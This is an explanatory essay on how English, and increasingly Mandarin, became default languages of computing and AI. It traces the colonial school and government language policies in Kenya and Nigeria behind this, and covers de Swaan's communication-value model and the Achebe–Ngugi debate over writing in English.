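# English and Chinese as default languages of technology, and the colonial history behind them

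## What a default language is and how one arises

A default language is the language, or variety of a language, that a system uses, expects or works best in unless someone makes an effort to change it. In computing and artificial intelligence, the default is nearly always English, though standard Mandarin Chinese is increasingly a second. Products support most other languages later, less well or never. British rule brought English to much of Africa, Asia and North America long before computers existed. English stayed in schools and government offices after that rule ended, and so became the language of much of the text from which machines now learn.

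*Closing the gap* (Okolo and Tano, 2024), an essay on the "digital language divide", reports that Google Translate supported 249 languages in December 2024. That is only about one in 29 of the 7,170 living languages that Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists in its 2026 edition.

When someone in Nairobi turns on a new phone, the default language of the first menu is English. Changing it takes half a minute if the maker supplied a Swahili version and the owner reads enough English to find the setting. When the owner then dictates a message in English, the speech recogniser writes down the wrong words because it learned from recordings of Americans and Britons. Here the default is an accent, and there may be no setting to change it, but the speaker can imitate the expected accent or give up and type. In Dakar, someone asks a chatbot a question in Wolof, the most widely spoken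 language of Senegal, and it answers in French or English. Quite possibly nobody at the company that built the chatbot ever made a decision about Wolof.

*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) describes the assumption behind such cases. When developers do not say which language their technology handles, everyone expects it to work for English, specifically the English of the United States or the United Kingdom.

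### Language models and the text behind them

The chatbot in Dakar runs on a language model, a program that calculates what text is likely to come next. It writes an answer by adding one likely piece of text at a time, recalculating after each, until the answer is complete. These pieces, called tokens, can be whole common words, fragments of rarer words or punctuation marks. The model uses a fixed list of tokens, which its makers usually compile by finding the letter sequences that recur most often in a large sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words get their own tokens and most Wolof words are split into fragments.

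The model's calculations depend on its parameters, typically billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training starts with pretraining, for which the makers assemble a corpus, a collection of text or speech used to study a language or train a model. For a large model, the corpus runs to trillions of tokens, much of it from the web. The model predicts each next token in the corpus, and after each batch of predictions an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. With enough repetition, the model learns spelling, grammar and a good deal about the world, though it learns far more about whatever the corpus covers well.

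A model that has only been pretrained is a poor assistant because it continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In post-training, people write examples of good answers and rate the model's answers, and further adjustments make the approved kinds of answer more likely.

Both stages bear on the Wolof question. If the corpus held little Wolof, the model is weak in the language. If the people who wrote and rated the examples worked mostly in English and a few other large languages, post-training has made an answer in French or English more likely than one in Wolof. In an interview published as Stanford University's *How AI is leaving non-English speakers behind*, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo says that models generally do well on tasks that resemble their training data and worse the further a task is from it.

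### What "low-resource" means

Researchers call Wolof a low-resource language, one with little digital text, speech or software. The term covers several different situations. Koyejo's account includes languages with few speakers, languages with many speakers but little digitised material, and languages that have both speakers and data but lack the means for computational work on them. Swahili is Koyejo's example of a big language in this position. Welsh, with under a million speakers, is better off, because people have documented it extensively and preserved the results in digital form. (Koyejo gives Swahili 200 million speakers and Ethnologue 95 million. The contrast with Welsh survives either figure.)

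So the number of speakers does rather little to determine how well technology supports a language. The Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan (2016), in *Dutch in the World Language System*, ranks Dutch 56th in the world by native speakers, with 25 million, but 14th by the total value of what its speakers produce. Dutch is also the language of a state, with courts, schools, archives and broadcasters that produce text and recordings every day, and most major software comes in a Dutch version. Swahili has several times as many speakers but much less money behind it.

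Some scholars dislike the label for this reason. Smart and colleagues report the criticism that "low-resource" is Eurocentric and treats language as a raw material to be mined and refined. Their own objection is more historical, that a language became low-resource, and stayed so, partly because a colonial language had taken over the official uses that generate written records. The term is still useful for describing the available data, but it misleads when people take it to mean that a language such as Wolof is itself lacking something.

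### How a default can arise without anyone imposing it

Some defaults are written rules. De Swaan reports that when English began to displace Dutch in the universities, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Science proposed the formula "Use Dutch as a rule, then English only if …". Language technology has few such rules. Its defaults mostly arise from many separate decisions, each reasonable for the person who makes it.

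*Words of the World* (de Swaan, 2001) gives the best-known account of how such decisions add up. It describes the world's languages as a hierarchy connected by multilingual people. Some 98 per cent of languages are "peripheral", and fewer than a tenth of people use them. About a hundred "central" languages, most of them national ones, connect the peripheral groups. A dozen "supercentral" languages, among them Arabic, Chinese, French and Swahili, connect the central ones, and English connects the supercentral ones. People mostly learn languages above their own in the hierarchy, so speakers of a peripheral language learn the central one much more often than the reverse.

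To explain the direction of learning de Swaan gives each language a communication value, Q, within whatever group of people is under study:

Q = prevalence × centrality

Prevalence is the share of all speakers in the group who know the language, and centrality is the share of the group's multilingual speakers who know it. Centrality matters because multilingual speakers act as go-betweens. Someone who learns a language that most of them know can communicate through them with people who do not speak it.

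In an imaginary district of 100 people, 42 are native speakers of Hill, 36 of River and 22 of Coast. Twenty people are bilingual: ten Hill natives and eight River natives have learned Coast, and two River natives have learned Hill. No Coast native has learned another language. Coast therefore has 40 speakers, a prevalence of 0.40. Of the 20 bilinguals, 18 know Coast, a centrality of 0.90. Multiplying the two gives a Q of 0.36. The table shows this calculation for all three languages, then repeats it after 10 and after 30 more people have learned Coast, half of them from Hill and half from River.

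| Language | Native speakers | All speakers at the start | Bilinguals who know it at the start | Q at the start | Q after 10 more learn Coast | Q after 30 more learn Coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 42 | 44 | 12 of 20 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| River | 36 | 36 | 10 of 20 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Coast | 22 | 40 | 18 of 20 | 0.360 | 0.467 | 0.672 |

Coast starts with the fewest native speakers, and with fewer speakers overall than Hill, yet it has the highest Q. A River speaker who can learn only one new language and chooses by Q picks Coast, and so does the neighbour. Each new learner raises the value of Coast for whoever decides next, and by the end its Q is nearly three times that of Hill. Nobody ordered this result or need have wanted it. In *A Political Sociology of the World Language System (1)*, de Swaan compares languages to industrial standards, which also become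 more useful to each user as others adopt them.

The example also shows where the theory is open to doubt. At the start, a River speaker with no second language would gain 42 new people to talk to directly by learning Hill, and only 32 by learning Coast. Coast wins at that stage only because of its go-betweens. It leads on direct contacts only in the last column, by 47 to 42. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, in *Europe's three language problems*, doubts that Q is needed. On this view, the probability of having to use a language predicts who will learn it and keep it up, and Q improves on that prediction little if at all. The former colonies offer a counterexample. At independence only a small elite knew the European language, so head counts alone would predict its decline, yet it kept spreading. Centrality can account for that, since the elite supplied so many of the go-betweens.

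De Swaan's wording of the measure has changed. The 2016 article multiplies the percentage of speakers by the percentage of multilinguals among them. Taken literally, that formula cancels out the number of speakers and ranks languages only by how many multilinguals know them. The version above keeps both factors. A calculation of Q for 23 official languages of the European Union put English at 0.194, German at 0.045 and French at 0.036, a much wider gap than any in the first round of the example.

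Software makers face a choice similar to the River speaker's. A company that can afford only one version of its product will write it in English, because that version also reaches people in other countries who have learned English. Users who know some English then switch to it when the product works badly in their own language. Their writing adds to the stock of English text, which makes English even cheaper for the next company to support. Someone in Dakar who gives up on Wolof and repeats a question in French adds to the stock of French text in the same way.

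### What the measure leaves out

In the example, 18 people already knew Coast at the start. The arithmetic depends on them but doesn't explain how they came to know it. Perhaps Coast people ran the only market, or had conquered the district and hired clerks.

Real languages very often become defaults through conquest. According to Piller and Grey (2018), in *General introduction*, the need to communicate beyond one's own group has frequently followed imperial expansion, and successful empires usually leave behind a lingua franca, a language that people without a shared first language use with one another. The first known lingua franca arose in Mesopotamia in the second millennium BCE. De Swaan's *Words of the World* describes today's language map as something like a composite of political maps from the last three centuries, and remarks that the map of official languages in Africa still looks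 much like the political map of 1920.

But conquest alone does not guarantee a lasting lead. German and Japanese spread with armies in the twentieth century and receded as soon as those armies lost. In Indonesia, Malay, an old regional trading language, replaced Dutch after independence. De Swaan can only guess why these languages failed to last. The occupations may have been too short, or national languages already too well established. Something has to keep a language in use until it has enough speakers to attract new learners, and schools and government jobs are the obvious candidates.

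Q also does not measure the effort of learning a language. By the last column of the table, 48 people have spent years learning Coast, while the 22 who grew up with it did not have to. De Swaan makes the same point about English, whose native speakers have the "great fortune" of being spared the effort. Who ought to bear the burden of a shared language is a question of justice that Q cannot answer.

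The political scientist Michael Morris (2004), in a review titled *Abram De Swaan, Words of the world*, grants that there is a hierarchy of languages but thinks it mostly reflects competition between states. Morris finds no proof that English holds a single world system together. Counts of speakers omit nationalism and the rise and fall of powers. Russian lost ground when Russia lost power, and Morris expected China's rise to promote Chinese. If Morris is right, the momentum of English could reverse, and this would be hard to predict from Q-values.

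### English and Mandarin in numbers

Ethnologue's 2026 figures give English 1,493 million speakers, of whom 372 million grew up with it and 1,121 million learned it as a second language. Mandarin has 1,183 million speakers, including 988 million native speakers and 194 million others. Ethnologue counts Cantonese, Shanghainese and other varieties of Chinese separately. These figures are rough because there is no agreed standard for how well a person must know a language to count as a speaker. Estimates using looser criteria have put English at two billion. By Ethnologue's figures, more than four in five people do not speak English.

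English and Mandarin have fairly similar total numbers of speakers, but three out of four English speakers learned the language in addition to another, compared with about one in six Mandarin speakers. Most of those Mandarin learners are probably people in China who grew up with a different variety of Chinese or with a minority language. The upward pattern of learning is very strong within China. *Words of the World* reports that some 18 million members of minorities had learned a variety of Chinese as a second language, while 1.2 million speakers of Chinese had learned a minority language. De Swaan found that Chinese played a rather minor part outside China, except among emigrants.

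English is a default nearly everywhere, including in places where hardly anyone speaks it at home. Chinese is a default mainly where a system's makers or expected users are Chinese. This assessment is based on where Chinese speakers live, but Chinese-built language models are now used far beyond those places.

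## How colonial rule made English the language of school, state and print in Africa

Few British people ever lived in Nigeria, and white farmers in Kenya remained a tiny minority, so most Africans in the two colonies had no English-speaking neighbours to learn from. Those who learned English learned it at school. It could get them jobs with the colonial government and the trading firms, which needed staff who could write it.

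### Schools, clerks and courts

Protestant missionaries opened schools in south-western Nigeria in the 1840s, before Britain annexed Lagos in 1861. They wanted converts who could read the Bible, which was a good reason to teach in Yoruba. But an ordinance of 1882 offered schools government grants for teaching English and none for teaching Yoruba. In Kenya, most mission schools date from after 1900. *Language Attitudes and their Implications for Language Planning in Kenya* (Musau, 2002) reports that children there usually learned in their own language for the first three classes, began Swahili in Class Three and started English shortly afterwards.

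Pupils who stayed in school long enough to learn English could become clerks. By the early 1920s African school leavers did practically all the clerical work of the colonial governments and firms, and largely staffed the railways and telegraphs. Pupils who went on to secondary school followed syllabuses that suited the Oxford and Cambridge Local Examinations. Only a few would apply to a European university, but all of them studied in English what the examiners in England required.

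Colonial government ran in several languages. A district officer in Kenya usually spoke Swahili to the people he governed, an officer in northern Nigeria had to pass an examination in Hausa, and village courts heard cases in the local language. But statutes, higher-court judgments and letters between departments were in English. A dispute that went to appeal therefore passed through an interpreter or clerk, and the record that survived was in English.

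### African languages first, English for a few

British officials generally did not try to teach English to everyone. The Phelps-Stokes Fund, an American charity, sent commissions to study African schooling in 1920 and 1924. The first commission proposed teaching in the pupils' own language in the lowest grades and in the ruling nation's language in the highest. In the middle grades, districts with many languages would use a widely spoken African one. The commissioners thought every people had a right to its own language but saw little advantage in preserving what they called "crude" dialects.

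According to Musau, the 1924 commission wanted Kenyan schools to stop teaching Swahili except on the coast, and to introduce English once children could read and write their own language. A government commission had given similar advice in 1919 and called Swahili a foreign language.

Ormsby-Gore's *Education Policy in British Tropical Africa* (1925), a memorandum by a committee advising the Colonial Office, turned this approach into general guidance. It called for schooling adapted to African conditions and for serious study of how to teach in African languages. Leopold Amery, the colonial secretary, told Parliament that he had sent it to the governments of the tropical African colonies and asked them to adopt it (Hansard, 1925). Frederick Lugard, who had governed Nigeria, and the missionary organiser J. H. Oldham also wrote a memorandum, now in the Bodleian Library in Oxford, on "the place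 of the vernacular", "vernacular" being the colonial term for a local language.

France, by contrast, made French the only classroom language in French West Africa by a decree of 1924. *The Languages of Literature in Africa* (1932), an article published by the International African Institute, describes teaching in African languages as the general policy in British territories, and notes that some other territories discouraged or banned it. European languages held a similar position in government under either policy. The linguist Salikoko Mufwene writes in *Language Practices in "Francophone Africa"* (2025) that the colonisers placed their own languages above African ones in government. The colonisers taught these languages to the African auxiliaries who dealt with everybody else.

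### Why Africans asked for more English

In July 1928 Ellen Wilkinson, a Labour member of Parliament, asked Amery whether it was a crime in British East Africa to teach a child to read English without a licence. Amery replied that Kenya licensed all teachers and had no specific penalty for teaching English. He added that children in the lowest classes understood their own language better. Another member, Josiah Wedgwood, objected that English was the best protection Africans could have against exploitation. In this exchange, critics of empire attacked the government for teaching too little English (Hansard, 1928).

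In *World English* (2002), the linguist Janina Brutt-Griffler makes this rationing central to an account of how English spread. Colonial economies needed many labourers and farmers but few clerks, and officials feared that people with an English education and no suitable post would turn to politics. They therefore gave most pupils a short schooling in local languages and kept English for a small group. Africans and Asians could see that English led to salaries and gave them a hearing with their rulers, and they pressed for more of it than officials wanted to supply. On this view, English spread largely because whole communities took it up for their own purposes, including ending colonial rule. Brutt-Griffler is arguing against the theory of linguistic imperialism, Robert Phillipson's term for the dominance of one language upheld by unequal power and resources between its speakers and others.

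Kenya between the wars fits this account quite well. According to Old Africa's *African Education in Early Colonial Kenya*, officials feared that academic schools would breed political activism and preferred to train industrial and agricultural workers. Kikuyu communities set up their own schools, and by 1935 Central Province had more than 50 licensed independent schools with about 2,500 pupils. The founders of a teachers' college at Githunguri let the government believe they were building a primary school until the opening ceremony, when the college's signboard went up. The Phelps-Stokes commissioners had met the same distrust among educated Africans, who feared that a special kind of schooling for Africans would be inferior.

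A defender of Phillipson's theory can accept all of this and still call the result imperial. Parents who chose English did so in a labour market where the government, the railway and the trading firms offered most of the office jobs and did their paperwork in English. The parents had no say in that. Northern Nigeria provides a rough test, because the emirs' administrations there worked in Hausa and a young man could hold a respected post without English. Demand for English schooling was much weaker than in the south. (Only a rough test, since the British also kept missionaries out of most of the Muslim north, and many Muslims distrusted Christian schools anyway.)

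Brutt-Griffler seems right that African parents pushed for English, and the critics seem right that they had reason to because the good jobs required it. Officials offered schooling in African languages without changing those requirements, so the schooling led almost nowhere and parents predictably wanted English instead.

### Why independent governments kept English

Much of the spread of English in Kenyan classrooms happened during the last decade of British rule. A royal commission of 1953–55 recommended teaching it as early as possible, and in 1958 schools began using it as the language of instruction from Class One. The novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, a pupil in those years, later described teachers punishing children who spoke Gikuyu. After independence in 1963, the Ominde Commission reviewed Kenya's schools in 1964 and kept English as the language of instruction from Class One. According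 to Musau, the same reform made Swahili a compulsory primary subject but not an examined one, so teachers and pupils neglected it until examinations began in 1984. The other languages got a daily storytelling period, though by 2002 schools were again teaching in them for the first three years where they were dominant locally.

Parliament also changed its language rules. In 1974 the ruling party decreed that members should debate in Swahili. Five years later members amended the constitution to allow English as well as Swahili. Bills were drafted in English throughout.

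Nigeria, independent since 1960, has several hundred languages. Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo are far larger than most of the others, and speakers of each had reason to fear the promotion of another. English remained the language of federal government. The 1979 constitution allowed the National Assembly to use the three big languages as well, once it had made adequate arrangements, but the Assembly still works in English. School policy has changed more. From 1977 the federal government asked schools to begin by teaching children in their own language or the local one, and in 2022 it extended this to all six primary years. In November 2025 the education minister, Tunji Alausa, announced a return to teaching in English from the start of school.

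Leaders often defended English as neutral between ethnic groups. This argument is partly convincing for Nigeria, but Kenya already had a neutral African language in Swahili, which no powerful group there claims as its own. Musau cites an estimate that over 65 per cent of Kenyans spoke Swahili, against 5 per cent for English. Neutrality therefore cannot fully explain why governments kept English. Laitin, Ramachandran and Walter (2016), in *Language of Instruction and Student Learning*, point to inertia, since colonial officials had designed the system to train a small elite of administrators and later governments had little need to change it. *Multilingualism is not a barrier to African economic development* (2026), a statement published at the University of Bern, accuses African rulers of using European languages to marginalise citizens who do not speak them.

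Musau collected 300 letters about English and Swahili published between 1963 and 1996 in Kenya's *Daily Nation* and its Swahili sister paper, *Taifa Leo*. Of these, 226 favoured Swahili, 52 favoured English and 22 wanted both. The letters are not a fair sample of public opinion, because the writers chose to write in and one of the papers is in Swahili. Supporters of Swahili wrote about unity, pride and identity, while supporters of English wrote about science, foreign contacts and getting on in life.

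Examinations in English also created a steady market for English schoolbooks. British teaching materials did well after independence, although American firms were much larger. *A Global British Language*, a study of publishers' archives in Britain, the United States and East Africa, traces this success to the colonial period.

### Which African languages lost speakers

English could become the language of courts and examinations without displacing the languages people spoke at home. In *Colonization, Globalization, and the Future of Languages in the Twenty-First Century* (2002), Mufwene explains this by distinguishing three kinds of colony. In trade colonies, such as the forts on the West African coast, contact was sporadic. It produced pidgins, simplified languages for dealing with outsiders, and did not significantly endanger any language. In settlement colonies, such as those of North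 America and Australia, Europeans came to stay. They became the majority in most of these places and ran the whole economy in their own language, so other people had to shift to it to make a living.

Most of colonial Africa consisted of exploitation colonies, which existed to supply raw materials. Europeans came for limited terms as officials or company employees and taught their language to few people. Kenya had more permanent settlers than Nigeria, but it also counts as an exploitation colony because Africans remained the great majority and most worked in jobs that needed no English.

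African languages in such colonies lost speakers mostly to other African languages. Colonial towns drew people from many places, who communicated in Hausa, Swahili, Wolof or Lingala. These became the languages of work and then of the home in the towns. They displaced small rural languages first in the cities and later in parts of the countryside. Mufwene finds the same pattern in Taiwan, where Chinese, the language of business, has endangered the island's older Formosan languages and English has played no part.

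*The role of colonial languages in language endangerment in Africa* calls this the view linguists most often offer but reopens the question, with good reason. Mufwene's explanation starts with colonial towns and jobs, so European rule remains a cause of the losses even where a European language did not replace the lost one. His argument also concerns only speech. A language can keep all its speakers and still have no part in law, science or the press, which a count of speakers would not show.

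### What English-medium schooling did to learning

Children who speak no English at home may struggle when taught in it, and their test scores are often very low. Orekan cites tests that Nigerian fourth-graders took in English in the 1990s. They averaged 32 per cent in numeracy and 25 per cent in literacy, and only 8 per cent could copy a five-line passage. These figures do not separate the effect of the language from that of crowded classrooms or missing books, which would require comparing similar children taught in different languages.

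An early comparison of this kind began in Nigeria in 1970, when the University of Ife started a project that taught primary pupils in Yoruba for all six years, with English as a subject. A comparison group followed the normal pattern of three years in Yoruba and three in English. The project's evaluators reported that the Yoruba group did better in school subjects and did not fall behind in English. Falola and Afolayan write in *A History of The Six-Year Primary Project in the Use of Yoruba* that many parents who do not speak English believe children do best if they learn only English. The reported results went against that belief. But the project also gave its classes a new curriculum, new textbooks and, in some cases, specialist English teachers, which may explain some of the gain.

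Laitin and colleagues had better data, from a part of Cameroon that Britain once administered, where schools teach in English. Twelve schools there taught the first three years in Kom, the local language, and then switched to English. Each had a nearby partner school of similar size and type that taught in English from the start. Independent evaluators tested the pupils in English and mathematics every year. The last column of the table gives the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread.

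| Grade | Kom-first pupils tested | Their average score | English-only pupils tested | Their average score | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 323 | 52% | 335 | 16% | 1.44 |
| 3 | 166 | 45% | 100 | 23% | 1.11 |
| 5 | 85 | 28% | 39 | 24% | 0.42 |

The early gaps are enormous for an educational experiment. They appear in English too, where the Kom-first pupils averaged 42 per cent in Grade 3 and the others 23. Two years after the switch most of the advantage had gone. What remained was in English, at 36 per cent against 29, while both groups averaged under 18 per cent in mathematics. The margin of error for the overall difference in Grade 5 includes zero. (Each test followed the curriculum for its grade, so the falling scores do not show that children forgot what they had learned.)

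Local inspectors chose the twelve schools because they considered them weak, so the assignment was not random, although the schools' earlier school-leaving results were almost identical to those of the partner schools. The Kom classes also received free textbooks, while families at the other schools had to buy their own and often did not. Laitin and colleagues doubt that this explains much, since free English textbooks had not raised scores in Kenya, apparently because most pupils could not read them. By Grade 5, 74 per cent of the Kom-first group and 88 per cent of the other group were missing from the data. Those who left had generally scored lowest, and more of them left the English-only schools, which probably makes the benefit of Kom look smaller than it was.

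The published version of the study, *The Legacy of Colonial Language Policies and Their Impact on Student Learning* (2019), estimates that teaching in Kom raised a child's chance of still being present by 22 percentage points in Grade 3 and 14 in Grade 5. It estimates that the gain in test scores remaining in Grade 5 was 0.40 to 0.60 standard deviations, but scores in both groups were so low that neither can have been learning much. A later paper by Laitin and Ramachandran finds that most of the evidence, including work from South Africa and Ethiopia, also indicates that relying on a colonial language few people use daily lowers attainment. Three years of teaching in a familiar language therefore seem too few. The Ife results suggest that six may be better, though neither project tried a full secondary education in an African language.

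### What was in writing when digitisation began

Laitin and colleagues noted in 2016 that no country in sub-Saharan Africa taught secondary school in a local language. Publishers therefore had little reason to produce a physics textbook in Yoruba or a history of Kenya in Luo.

By the 1990s, when governments, publishers and libraries were starting to computerize their holdings, nearly every kind of text that Kenya and Nigeria produced existed in English, including the statutes and law reports, most of the official archives, the schoolbooks for almost every subject and the leading national newspapers. Swahili came next in Kenya, with a daily paper, part of the parliamentary record and the books for one school subject. There was much more Swahili text in Tanzania, whose government used the language in primary schools and offices. Newspapers had been published in Yoruba since 1859 and in Hausa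 since the 1930s. Both languages also had Bibles, novels and school readers, but very little law or science. For many smaller languages, the only books were a missionary's dictionary and some scripture.

The British preference for teaching the lower grades in African languages left behind primers and people who could write them. Wolof spread through Senegal much as Hausa spread through northern Nigeria, but far less had been printed in Wolof by the end of colonial rule. The difference between British and French school policy is probably one reason.

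Kenya's libraries held mostly English books and a smaller number in Swahili, although thirteen times as many people spoke Swahili as English, according to an estimate that Musau cites. In Cameroon, there were no Kom textbooks on the market when the twelve schools began teaching in Kom, so the project had to supply them.

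## What African writers and philosophers have argued about English

By the early 1960s, colonial schools had produced a generation of African novelists, poets and philosophers who wrote in English and spoke other languages at home. They knew the benefits of English firsthand but disagreed about what they had lost to it. Their debate is easy to follow because they read one another's work and often replied by name.

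### Makerere and Obi Wali's attack

In June 1962 writers from several parts of Africa met for ten days at Makerere University College in Kampala, Uganda. In *African Writers meet in Uganda*, Fonlon lists the novelist Chinua Achebe and the playwright Wole Soyinka among the Nigerians, and Ezekiel Mphahlele among the South African exiles. The organisers called it "A Conference of African Writers of English Expression". Ngugi wa Thiong'o, then a student at Makerere, qualified with two short stories. Shaaban Robert, the leading Swahili poet of the time, and D. O. Fagunwa, who had published several books in Yoruba, did not qualify because they didn't write in English. The first item on the agenda was "What is African literature?", and nobody managed to define the term.

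The Congress for Cultural Freedom helped pay for the meeting. The American CIA had been funding the Congress, but according to Literary Hub's *On the Rise—and Cost—of the African Novel in English*, this was not known at the time. Ngugi later cited this funding as a case of foreign powers steering African culture. The money may help explain why the meeting took place and whom it left out, but most of the guests had chosen English before they were invited.

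The Nigerian critic Obi Wali attacked the conference in the magazine *Transition* the following year. His arguments in *The Dead End of African Literature* vary greatly in strength. One is that French literature differs from German literature because its authors write in French, so "African literature in English" makes no more sense than Italian literature in Hausa. By that rule, there is no Irish or Brazilian literature either. Wali also predicted that writing in English would lead to "sterility", which has proved badly wrong. Soyinka won the Nobel Prize in 1986, and Abdulrazak Gurnah, a novelist from Zanzibar who writes in English, won it in 2021.

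Wali's argument about readers is much harder to answer. Nigeria celebrated its independence with a performance of Soyinka's *A Dance of the Forests*, which Wali estimated fewer than one Nigerian in a hundred could understand. His figure is a guess, but the great majority of Nigerians in 1960 could not have followed a difficult play in English.

Wali answered the objection that Nigeria has too many languages for this to work by pointing out that Europe has many languages too, and that Europeans translate. Milton wrote Latin with ease and still wrote his major poems in English. Wali's reply is fair, but few people could translate a Yoruba novel directly into Igbo or Hausa, so such a novel would probably have reached most other Nigerians through English.

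Wali also pointed out a contradiction in the conference's report, which advised African writers to think and feel in their own language and then look for an English approximation. He asked why writers should discard the original and publish the approximation if the real work happens in the African language.

### Achebe's case for a new English

Achebe (1965), in *English and the African Writer*, answered that authors do not write by thinking a sentence in Igbo and then mechanically converting it into English. He would have agreed that writing that way was pointless.

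Achebe's own case starts from the politics of Nigeria, which the British created for their own purposes out of hundreds of separate communities and left with one language in which those communities could talk to each other. He therefore called writing in English Nigeria's national literature, because it had an actual or potential audience throughout the country. He classed writing in Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba as ethnic literature, since each language was open to only one group. He acknowledged that English had come with "racial arrogance and prejudice", but saw no reason to reject a useful language because of them.

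Two meetings show what Achebe valued in English. When the Kenyan poet Joseph Kariuki visited him, the two men felt they already knew each other, because each had read the other's work in English. When Achebe visited Shaaban Robert in 1960, they had "no real contact". Robert gave him two books of poems, which Achebe treasured but could not read.

Achebe believed an African could learn English well enough to write literature in it. As for whether an African could learn to use it like a native speaker, he wrote, "I hope not." He thought a world language must accommodate many kinds of use, and he wanted an English that could carry African experience while remaining readable to outsiders. To illustrate this, he rewrote a speech from his novel *Arrow of God* in ordinary English. In the speech, the chief priest of a group of Igbo villages in the 1920s explains to one of his sons why the son must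 join the Christians.

| What the priest tells his son | In the novel | In the rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Why he is sending him | "be my eyes there" | "as my representative among those people" |
| What he hopes to gain | "you will bring home my share" | "just to be on the safe side" |
| Why people must adapt | "The world is like a Mask, dancing" | "One has to move with the times" |
| What will happen to those who do not | they "will be saying had we known tomorrow" | they "may well regret their lack of foresight" |

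The English in the middle column is grammatical, and a reader in London can follow all of it. The images are new, and one of them explains why the priest puts a son among the Christians. A masked dancer at an Igbo festival moves about, so a spectator who wants to see the mask properly has to move as well. In the same way, a family that stays in one place sees only one side of what is going on. "Move with the times" gives no reason, and it makes the priest sound like a cautious administrator. Achebe commented that the material is the same but only the first version is in character.

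The example shows that English can do more than its stock phrases suggest, but not that it can do everything Igbo can, because Achebe compared two kinds of English and printed no Igbo version. He also admitted that some readers would miss things. In one poem, J. P. Clark compares rainwater spreading across a floor to ants leaving firewood, and a reader who has never made a fire with ant-ridden wood will get less from the comparison.

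Other writers went further in changing English. The Nigerian novelist Gabriel Okara translated expressions from Ijaw almost word for word, and had to train himself not to think in English first. Achebe admired Amos Tutuola's English, which he called "a half-strange dialect."

Achebe said much less about whether an African writer *ought* to use English. Abandoning one's mother tongue "looks like a dreadful betrayal", he wrote, but "I have been given this language and I intend to use it." He hoped that others would go on writing in African languages, as Fagunwa had, so that the two literatures could flourish side by side. This hope was the weakest part of the essay, because examinations in English had given English books a guaranteed market and most books in African languages had no such market.

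Achebe seems to have tired of the subject. In *Thoughts on the African Novel*, he recalls that he refused outright when the organisers of another conference asked him to talk about the African writer and English.

### Ngugi on language and memory

Ngugi wa Thiong'o made the longest case against English in *Decolonising the Mind* (1986). By then he had published four novels in English and had stopped writing fiction in the language.

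Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o begins his argument by distinguishing between language as a means of communication and language as a carrier of culture. Every language is the first for all its users, but the second for only some of them. Danes use English to talk to foreigners, and keep their stories, jokes and history in Danish. The English use English both to communicate and to carry their culture.

Ngugi describes communication as having three layers. The bottom layer is what Marx called the language of real life, meaning the relations people enter into when they work together. Speech grows out of those relations, and writing represents speech. When all three match, children learn to read the words that people around them use about the life they lead. Over generations, the same exchanges build up a culture, a store of values and images from which people learn who they are. Ngugi calls this store a people's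 "collective memory bank". Children receive it through stories and books in a particular language.

Ngugi argues that schools that teach in a foreign language harm children in two ways. They separate what a child reads and writes from what the child says and does at home. They also replace the child's images of the world. A child who learns about the world from English books sees it from Europe, and may come to see Africa, and themselves, from outside. Ngugi calls the result colonial alienation. He thinks the colonisers' real aim was to control African wealth, and that this alienation helped them because people who despise their own culture are easier to rule.

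His evidence comes mostly from his own childhood. He grew up near Limuru in a family of about thirty, where adults told animal stories in Gikuyu round the fire and the children retold them the next day while picking tea and pyrethrum. His first four years of school were also in Gikuyu. After the government declared a state of emergency in 1952, it took over the independent Kikuyu schools, and teaching switched to English.

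Teachers gave a button to one pupil in the morning, who had to pass it to anyone he heard speaking Gikuyu, and that pupil had to do the same. In the evening the last holder named the child who had handed it over, that child named the one before, and so on until the teachers had a list of everyone caught speaking Gikuyu. Those children received three to five strokes of the cane or had to wear a metal plate round the neck with words such as "I am stupid" or "I am a donkey". Some paid fines they could hardly afford. Ngugi objects partly because this taught children to inform on one another.

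Exam results in English also determined who could continue in school. A boy in Ngugi's class of 1954 earned distinctions in every other subject but failed English, so he failed the whole examination and ended up working on the buses. Ngugi, who had ordinary passes and a credit in English, went to one of the best secondary schools in the colony.

His examples of the effect on the imagination are striking. The Kenyan scholar Micere Mugo read *King Solomon's Mines* as a girl and for a long time was terrified of old African women, because of a character in it called Gagool. (Mugo might have got the same fright from a Gikuyu translation, so the example tells against the book at least as much as against English.)

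In 1977 Ngugi published *Petals of Blood*, a novel in English that harshly criticizes Kenya's rulers, and a government minister spoke at the launch. Later that year he co-wrote a Gikuyu play, *Ngaahika Ndeenda* ("I Will Marry When I Want"), which peasants and workers near Limuru performed. The authorities stopped the play within weeks and then detained Ngugi for a year without trial. The contrast is some of the best evidence for his view of audiences. A crowd at a play alarms a government more than a reader of a novel does, but the government still apparently cared much more about what Ngugi told farmers in Gikuyu than about what he told graduates in English.

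Ngugi wrote a novel in Gikuyu in prison, and the guards confiscated it. A new commissioner of police looked through the manuscript, found nothing wrong with it and gave it back. Ngugi told Wisconsin Public Radio that perhaps the commissioner could not read Gikuyu.

Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o asked Achebe and Okara why African writers should work so hard to enrich English. He argued that they could have spent the effort on Igbo or Ijaw, and on translating Tolstoy, Einstein and Plato. He accepted that they had talent, but called their work Afro-European literature. He also mocked its English-speaking peasants, who he said existed only in novels.

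Ngugi wa Thiong'o accepts that Kenyans can use English without losing themselves, as Danes do, if they are first educated in their own languages. Danish children learn to read in Danish and go on studying in it. He argues that Kenyan children should have the same start in their own languages, after which they can learn English, Russian or Chinese without harm. So he objects to an education that leaves out the mother tongue, and Achebe need not have disagreed with him on that point. In a later essay, Achebe said that Ngugi had come to believe in either one language or the other, whereas he himself had always wanted both.

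A second reply is that Ngugi's theory overstates the importance of language. He himself says that missionaries translated the Bible into even very small African languages, and that corrupt politicians lie to voters in excellent Gikuyu. He concludes that writing in African languages is a necessary first step but is useless unless the content serves workers and peasants. That is consistent, but it means that a text's language does not determine whether it frees or oppresses people.

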